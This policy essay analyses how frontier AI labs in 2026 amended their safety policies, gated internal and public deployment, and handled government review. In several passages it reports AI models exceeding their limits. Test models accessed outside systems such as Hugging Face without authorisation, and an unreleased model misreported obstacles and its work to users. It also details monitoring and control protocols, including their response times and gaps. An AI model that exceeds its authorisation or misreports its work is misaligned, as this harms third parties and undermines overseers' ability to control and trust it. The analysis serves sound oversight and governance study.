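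The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and shares final approval of the company's risk assessments with the chief executive. The two people who decide whether Anthropic's risk assessments are adequate can therefore also propose a different rule.

Holden Karnofsky, writing for himself rather than Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had explicitly warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

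If replacing *P*, the rule for single steps, is itself a permitted step, a company can amend the rule on Monday and on Tuesday release a model that the old rule would have blocked. The rule therefore constrains the company only as much as the procedure for amending it does. Wording the threshold more carefully can't prevent such a release, because the company can change the wording.

### The amendments of 2024 and 2025

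Before issuing version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and published a list of shortfalls. It had finished its latest tests three days late. It had replaced the specified tests of autonomy without amending the policy, although one reading of the text required an amendment. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had done more than minimal harm to safety.

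Version 2.0 then brought the rule closer to what the company had been doing. Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin and prespecified tests with a requirement that it argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. Reaching one threshold, the ability of a model to copy itself and survive on its own, would now lead to more testing instead of automatically triggering ASL-3 protections.

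Outsiders could have checked each fixed number that Anthropic removed, though its reasons for the changes were respectable. Frequent deadlines had pushed staff to repeat tests when they could have been improving them, and Anthropic had decided that self-copying at the level it first considered didn't call for ASL-3. The three-day delay was also a trivial breach, and outsiders know about it because Anthropic reported it.

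In version 2.1 of the policy, released in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. That is probably true, but the promise had also required the company to set the next level's tests before it had a model ready for them.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and changed a footnote about security. The ASL-3 standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so Anthropic didn't have to be able to stop a very skilled employee controlled by a government. The new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders separately, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee acting alone. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections later that month.

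Anthropic called the revision minor. Its main worry about weapons was that large numbers of people might get an unguarded model, more likely through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so excluding them hardly changed the risk. For automated AI research, the danger was mostly sabotage by the model.

That argument may well be right, and no source shows that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. But the changelog cites no new evidence, so Anthropic could have made the same argument in version 2.1, six weeks earlier, when fewer people would have suspected it of adjusting the standard to fit the product.

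### A second document for California

SB 53 obliged large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so it mattered which document counted as Anthropic's framework under the law. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Anthropic said the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for dangers such as threats to human existence, while the law defines its terms with specific thresholds. It also wanted to keep the policy focused on its most important measures.

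Zvi was less charitable in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that Anthropic had shown it would make one submission for the law and another "for real". Keeping the two documents separate could produce a more ambitious policy, because a company may promise more in a document that can't lead to a fine. But it also means Anthropic could rewrite its best-known promise without necessarily changing the text that a regulator enforces. If the promise had been in the legal document, the state would have had a direct interest in the change.

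### Version 3.0 and Anthropic's reasons

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. It replaced the Responsible Scaling Policy fourteen days after the announcement.

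Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, but the old policy had committed Anthropic to making its own models acceptably safe whatever the others did. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, also argued against unilateral commitments while rivals advance.

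Anthropic also argued that nobody could yet specify which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold or which protections would then be enough. It had found lists of required controls "overly rigid", so it preferred to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. It hoped that ambitious but achievable public goals would push its teams to do difficult work, as it thought the old policy had. Karnofsky also argued that the old framework put the company under great pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities.

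The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic publishes its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". It also reports on its models' dangers every three to six months. The main wording changes across versions are below.

| Subject and version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for comprehensive tests (2.0) | Three months | Six months of accumulated improvements |
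| Tests for the next safety level (2.1) | Defined by the time models reach the current level | No such commitment |
| Insiders outside the ASL-3 standard (2.2) | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" |
| Proceeding without safeguards (3.0, new wording taken from 3.4) | "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | On the industry-wide standards, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
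| Doubled progress (3.1) | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Doubled progress in overall AI capabilities, not doubled productivity of researchers |
| A flat or slowing pace that would be far slower without AI (3.4) | Unclear whether it meets the threshold | Does not meet it |
| Staff who see unredacted risk reports (3.4) | Everyone with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |

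Some amendments tightened the policy. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside review of a risk report and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewer. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a public report.

Anthropic changed the aim, *Q*, as well as the rule. The old aim was to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, and the new one is to reduce risk from the industry as a whole. The change can be called a loophole only if it is judged against the old aim, which Anthropic openly gave up.

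People who had relied on that aim were angry. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's essay recalled employees saying in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold Anthropic to it. The policy's text had always allowed amendments, so these employees described it inaccurately. But if Anthropic's staff told people that the promise was firm, the company can't fully answer them by pointing to the amendment procedure.

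### What remains of the pause

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both defined by what its competitors are doing. Both situations concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not commit to delaying.

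That leaves out the case of a careless competitor close behind, which Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. In that case, the company says it would strongly consider pausing, though it has no obligation to, and since version 3.1 the text has made clear that it is free to pause. As an extra check, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report if an argument about competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

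Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its commitments apply only when the evidence is clear or strong, so uncertainty usually releases it from them, much as uncertainty about long-range autonomy worked in OpenAI's favour. The commitment for a company in the lead may rarely apply. The policy doesn't define "soon", and Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

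### The threshold Anthropic declared in November

The threshold for automated AI research has two routes. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI is making progress dramatically faster. For the second route, let *r* be the pace of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, *c* the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and *h* the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help. Version 3.4 requires

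*r* ≥ 2 × max(*c*, *h*).

It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that the acceleration will grow if the trend continues.

Suppose progress once ran at 10 points a year without AI's help, but would now run at only 6 because chips are scarce. With AI's help it runs at 12. AI has doubled what the pace would otherwise be, but the threshold is 20, so Anthropic hasn't reached it. The July revision made clear that a steady or slowing pace doesn't count, even when AI is responsible for much of it. Anthropic argued that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep speeding up the development of better ones.

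That revision took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's next risk report assessed its models as of 15 July. The report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. It is unclear whether the earlier wording would have produced a different answer, but clarifying a definition one week before applying it invites the suspicion that it would have.

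On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other a trend.

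The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model, and its commitments to delay also depend on such models. Anthropic has said the threshold is met but has not named a model that meets it, so the policy leaves it unclear whether any of these duties now apply.

The policy's other consequences are plans for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development, and more thorough testing of models and safeguards. Anthropic had already carried out one of these plans by 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It had built an internal system for finding jailbreaks, meant to outperform its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. None of the plans requires the company to stop training or releasing models.

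Anthropic nevertheless slowed down. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei's essay recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Amodei described it as a small first step and said Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

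### Is an honest flexible rule better than a strict one?

Karnofsky's argument about pressure implies a trade-off between strict rules and honest assessments. Under a strict rule, admitting that a model is dangerous may set the company back months, so its staff will find reasons to doubt the danger. If the consequences are milder, staff can be more honest and the company can respond sensibly.

Suppose a model has crossed a threshold. Under a strict rule, the company admits this with probability *a* and then adopts full protection, worth 1. Under a flexible rule, it admits this with probability *b* but then adopts protection worth only *v*. The flexible rule gives more protection on average if *bv* > *a*. If the company admits the danger 30% of the time under the strict rule and 90% under the flexible one, the flexible rule is better as long as its protection is worth more than a third of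 full protection.

Anthropic's record in 2026 fits Karnofsky's account of *a* and *b*. In February, under the old policy, it found that a model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that the judgement was getting harder. In November, under the new policy, it declared a threshold met before it had proof. But AI had also improved a great deal in those nine months, and the thresholds were different. The declaration appeared in a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it. Investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out a serious risk, so securities law may explain Anthropic's candour as much as the new policy does.

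The weaker part of the argument is *v*. Under a flexible rule, the company chooses its response after it knows what it would give up. Anthropic chose a substantial delay in November, but it set the length itself and could have chosen no delay. Zvi quotes Amodei himself as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

The trade also assumes that the company decides whether it has crossed the threshold. If outsiders decided, the pressure Karnofsky describes would matter much less, and a strict rule could keep its full protection. METR's work in 2026 suggests that outsiders can do much of the assessment. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviewed researchers, and reached conclusions that differed from the company's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic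 redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redactions make METR's conclusions hard for anyone else to check, but an outsider who can see the evidence can decide whether a threshold applies without publishing it.

### Rules for changing rules

The simplest fix would be a notice period of, say, 60 days after publication for any amendment that weakens the policy. Amendments that strengthen it could still take effect at once. Under this rule, the change to the security footnote would not have taken effect until 13 July 2025, and Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard for Claude Opus 4 or hold the model back. The new research threshold would not have taken effect until 6 September 2026, so the August risk report would have used the old wording.

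Someone would have to decide which amendments weaken the policy. One test is whether the new text permits any release that the old text would have forbidden. If it does, the change is a weakening, even if it comes with improvements, as it did in version 3.4. This test would also delay some sensible weakenings, such as the longer testing interval of 2024, but waiting 60 days to run fewer tests does little harm.

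Notice gives critics time to object, but the company can ignore them. Requiring outside approval would prevent that. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can already veto the choice of reviewers for Anthropic's risk reports, but the board only has to consult it about changes to the policy. Extending that veto to amendments that weaken the policy would be a small formal change. But the trust is still part of Anthropic's own structure, and it would face the same pressure as the board from the argument about competitors.

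Amodei's proposed legislation goes further by letting regulators block the training, internal use or commercial release of a model whose risks they found unacceptable. A company could not then lift the block by rewriting its own policy. The legislation would also meet Anthropic's main objection to the old pause, since it would bind Anthropic's American competitors too, though not foreign developers.

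A third protection would keep the old rule in force for any model already in training when the company publishes an amendment, and for later versions built from that model. Engineers could still correct a bad rule, but the correction wouldn't apply to the product they were about to sell. A company that wanted to use the new rule sooner would have to train a new model from scratch, which few would do to avoid a few weeks of safety work.

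The drawback is that an outdated rule would stay in force for a whole generation of models. If Anthropic had been bound in this way in February 2026 and a reckless competitor had then pulled ahead, Anthropic might have had to pause a model even though it believed that pausing would make the world less safe. An exemption could cover such a case if somebody outside the company grants it for a named model and publishes the reason.

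Anthropic already accepts part of this principle for its Roadmap. It says it will strive not to make goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them", and it keeps an archive of former goals with their original wording and target dates. It has made no equivalent promise about the thresholds in the policy itself.

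## Internal use before public release: OpenAI in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that models it was testing had accessed, without authorisation, the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data shared by developers. The public had no access to these versions of the models, so no rule about public launches applied to them. Anthropic had changed its policy shortly before the old wording would have mattered. In OpenAI's case, the models had not yet reached the stage at which most of the company's checks took place.

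### Why a gate at launch comes too late

A check before public launch works well for a model that only writes text, because an employee who gets a dangerous answer during testing can discard it. But a model that can run programs and use a network can affect people outside the company while it is still being tested. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised the company over GPT-5.3-Codex, compared this to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not on board (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*).

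Testing can be riskier than public use because developers look for dangerous abilities by deliberately setting hard tasks for versions that rarely refuse requests. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face incident (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic's Claude models also lacked the monitoring used on public versions when they reached three companies' systems without authorisation during tests. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that the safety tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

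OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already covered some internal use and development before July, once a model reached a capability threshold. But such a rule can't apply until someone has measured the capability, and measuring it may itself be dangerous. In its separate governance framework, OpenAI wrote that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which permits an early assessment without requiring one.

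The amount of internal use also matters. Suppose each task that staff give a test version carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unauthorised action outside the company, and they run 20,000 tasks before launch. (Both figures are invented.) If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such action is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%.

Even a perfect launch gate would leave this 86% unchanged, because all the tasks take place before the gate. To lower the figure, the developer would have to make each task safer or run fewer of them, without yet knowing how dangerous the model was.

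### Two disclosures in July

The models in the Hugging Face incident were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. Some customers already had access to Sol, but the version in the test lacked its usual restrictions. Any approval OpenAI had given the customer version was therefore no evidence that the test version was safe to run.

A day before that announcement, OpenAI had disclosed safety and alignment failures in another unreleased model. The model could work on a problem for long periods, which gave it more chances to do things its users didn't want. Staff had used it on open-ended tasks, including work that led to the disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*. OpenAI paused internal use after the failures, then restored limited access with better safeguards.

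The model had also reached an outside system without authorisation, at least ten weeks before OpenAI told the public. Transformer pointed out that in the meantime the company had publicised the mathematical result without mentioning any misbehaviour.

OpenAI deserves some credit for the pause. No law required it to withdraw the model, and doing so slowed the company's own research. The episode also shows that internal deployment can be a useful stage of release, because OpenAI's monitoring of real use revealed behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. Microsoft's small trial in India could have done the same if someone had read the complaints. However, such a trial can harm people outside the company who never agreed to it, and in OpenAI's case the public waited more than two months to hear about it.

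### What staff had said about monitoring

Months before the July incident, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. The New York Times, which had seen the messages, reported this in an article carried by DT Next.

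Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, answered that the company was committed to safety, took all concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said OpenAI had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. He didn't dispute the exchange in his quoted remarks.

OpenAI's statements support part of the complaint. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Gioino added that, according to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, its monitoring had failed to flag what the models were doing. It is unclear whether the monitoring the two employees wanted would have done better.

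The executives' reply also shows how a launch date can affect work done long before the launch. When release approval requires test results, the company must finish the tests before it can sell the model. If no rule covers how staff run those tests, the easiest way to save time is to run them with less protection.

In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

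### The rules OpenAI added

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let work resume case by case. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and on 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. In addition to these one-time decisions, OpenAI introduced several lasting rules between August and November.

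OpenAI's monitoring system uses detectors to inspect the model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the company pages its safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors, which gives research teams a reason to want exceptions.

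If both steps take their full time, the model can continue for an hour after the system first finds a problem. By November, OpenAI could stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's post on managing frontier risk. So nearly all of that hour would be spent noticing the problem and deciding to give the instruction.

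In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had introduced a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" for Astra before broader internal deployment (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He described this internal gate only for Astra.

Later that month OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. OpenAI wants to use them earlier, when deciding whether to continue training a model whose eventual abilities nobody knows. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft would be hard, because each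 new level of AI capability brings unexpected complications. For now, OpenAI has called only for the structured documentation described above.

On 18 November, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The first is the more important addition because a mistake during internal deployment could spread widely. Staff can give a model at that stage access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure.

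The table shows how much each rule leaves to the company's judgement.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides | What remains discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Reinforcement learning or tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; any use of Astra with tools | Safety, security and research teams | Whether an alarm is false |
| Alignment evaluation | Broader internal use of Astra | Lehane names nobody | What counts as "broader" and what result is good enough |
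| Safety cases for training | Continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | How strong the argument must be |
| Review between stages | Moving to internal or external deployment | OpenAI, with oversight by the board's committee | Whether the Safety Advisory Group also reviews the conclusion |
| Preparedness Framework | Reaching a High or Critical threshold | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Whether to accept the advice |

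The Safety Advisory Group has a weaker role in the review between stages than under the Preparedness Framework, where it makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The review's conclusions may go to the group, so some may never reach it. If the reviewers can decide which cases are minor enough to settle themselves, the group will depend on their judgement.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees both processes. Its remit covers model development as well as deployment, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that watches OpenAI's corporate structure. The group says the committee "supposedly" has an effective right to approve the company's actions, which would include the right to halt a release. A committee with that power could also halt internal use, but only if someone told it in time. OpenAI's directors learned about the Indian test of GPT-4 from an employee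 in a corridor conversation.

OpenAI also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). This has made it harder to see who prepares the evidence for these bodies.

Good evidence from one stage may not hold at the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Those tests understated how well the models behaved, but tests can also err in the other direction. Internal use is more realistic, but it reflects the work of OpenAI's own researchers, and the company acknowledges that findings from it may not apply elsewhere. A separate review before each new stage therefore makes sense, provided the reviewers don't simply reuse the previous stage's evidence.

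### A release that OpenAI called off

The launch gate did work on 28 September, when OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, named the model's two faults described earlier, in staying within its authorisation and in telling users about its work. Jain told CBS News that keeping a model within its limits trades off against stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult.

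But the circumstances made that decision easier than usual. On 20 September a model in training had gained unauthorised internet access, and OpenAI had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A launch soon afterwards would have been hard to defend, so this case is weak evidence of what the company would do without a recent incident and with a competitor close behind.

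Jain's explanation was about releasing models to users, but the same faults matter inside the company, where a model may have access to source code and internal messages. If a model tends to exceed its authorisation, refusing to sell it protects customers but not the staff who still use it, or anyone whose systems it can reach from OpenAI's network.

OpenAI later published system cards for GPT-6.2. They cover both faults Jain named, with tests of whether agents get around explicit denials or hide obstacles from users.

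### When a model never leaves the company

If a company honestly applies its launch approval rules while its models become harder to control, more of those models will stay in internal use. People at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating this by 24 November, according to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. It reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some people had proposed reserving future frontier models for internal use, while others questioned whether to train new ones at all.

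There are good reasons to keep a dangerous model inside the company, because the developer knows who is using it and can watch them closely, and criminals can't simply buy access. Some of the people Mills describes would let outsiders benefit through narrower products for science or mathematics, without access to the model itself.

But the company would still get most of the model's commercial and scientific value, so it would be under less pressure to fix the faults. It would probably also use the model to build the next one. OpenAI disclosed that the computing power it devotes to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer. A model with a hidden flaw could introduce errors into its successor's training or into the software that monitors it. Employees with privileged access could misuse an unrestricted version, and someone who got past the company's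 security could steal it.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, described earlier, delays one kind of internal use. Anyone who knows the dates can check whether Anthropic kept to the wait, but OpenAI's review between stages can't be checked this way. However, the wait is useful only if staff spend it testing the model. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

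Outsiders learn much less about a model that stays internal, because public release usually brings a system card, independent tests and complaints from users. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and the largest must report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But they file the reports privately with a state office, and the law sets no minimum standard for the safety measures in them. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thought that even the Hugging Face incident seemed to fall outside the law's reporting requirement.

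### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to OpenAI. If the company kept that promise, outsiders could examine the internal stages that a launch gate misses. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI said this work also supported its commitments under a voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House.

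The assignments differ a good deal, as Zvi set out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The two organisations have agreed only provisionally on a second, broader assessment of monitoring.
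- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight more weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Depending on the assignment, assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, and can talk to researchers. This is far more access than an outside tester gets from using a finished product, and it includes models the public can't use.

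Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. A stricter rule covers conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

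Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to the company's Slack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that employees are valuable to outside researchers because they point out what the researchers have missed.

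OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that they have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally.

Three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October saw the terms as a retreat. In a letter to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee that month, they had urged the company to keep Altman's promise and not to use their dismissal to justify restricting outside auditors (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). The dismissals reportedly concerned improper sharing of information during work with outsiders, but the researchers said they had acted within the company's norms at the time. Whichever account is right, employees who have watched colleagues lose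 their jobs over contact with outsiders may be more hesitant to speak to an assessor.

The critics are right about the promise, since assessors who could talk only to approved staff and had no access to Slack did not have the access of a normal employee. OpenAI could still defend the programme as a cautious start, because assessors with unlimited access could leak trade secrets or the details of security flaws. Zvi and Nathan Calvin of Encode both welcomed it as a start, though Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow.

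Zvi's more serious objection for release gates is that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor with that job could check whether reviewers approved a model for internal deployment before staff first received it. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, which would have come closer to this. Transluce's second assignment should include information on how test results affect release decisions. But Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public wouldn't see its findings on a model that OpenAI decided never to release.

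## Government review and legal definitions of a new model

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Ten days later his administration imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models its customers were already using. Unlike the assessors inside OpenAI, who see only what the company has agreed to show them, a government can stop a release. But officials still have to decide which models a review covers and whether it extends to the next version.

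### What the order asks of developers

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out the procedure for frontier models in one section. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has reached the threshold. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

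All of this is optional for the developer. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security argued that Trump couldn't lawfully have imposed one by order, because he would have needed authority from a new or existing statute, and the order invokes none.

The 30-day period is a maximum, so a developer that gave officials a model for only one weekend would still be acting within the order. Mondaq reported that the administration had earlier considered 90 days. The period also comes before release to trusted partners, which may happen long before the public launch. For example, a developer could give the government version A on 1 March, give it to partners on 31 March, and launch version B on 1 June after two more months of training. The government would have had the full 30 days with version A, but the order does not call for it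 to review version B before the public receives it.

The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials find something alarming. They can tell the developer, but under the order the developer is free to release the model anyway.

### Models outside the review

A developer can decline to take part in government review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined, the criteria were narrow, or the review was too short to identify the risks.

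The order's criteria are narrow because the benchmark measures only cyber ability. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. Companies test for biological risks under their own frameworks, but the company would then control the only check on such a model's release.

The agencies had until 1 August to turn the order into a working framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August report on White House meetings with the industry, gives the fullest account of the result. By that account, a covered model is closed-source and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. These risks could include biological weapons, which would make the framework broader than the order's benchmark. But the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

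The framework does clearly exclude open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer with a model too dangerous to sell without a review could publish the weights without one. As with Google's "experimental" label, the developer's duty depends on how it chooses to release the model. The consequences are worse here, because a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall weights that people have copied. No source suggests that any company has chosen open release for this reason, and giving away an expensive model would be a costly way to avoid 30 days of review. Officials may have left open models out to encourage them. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) cites people familiar with the meeting who said the framework could include open models later.

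The order also doesn't specify whether a model that officials have already reviewed needs a new review if the developer makes it faster, gives it new tools or trains it for another month. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release. The order's timing makes that difficult. If partners use a model for two months before the public does, a version submitted before the partners get it can be close to the final one only if the developer stops improving it.

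### A rule that few people can read

The White House finished the framework on time and decided not to publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework was unclassified, but the government's benchmarks and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Other companies, researchers and allied governments would have to guess how the framework worked, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

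Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that officials showed the final text to companies at a meeting in early August but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have partly relied on memory. A month after the meeting, people involved still didn't know how to engage with the government, who would review models, or how to define a covered model. One described the definition as the government telling companies "you know when you're making" a new frontier model.

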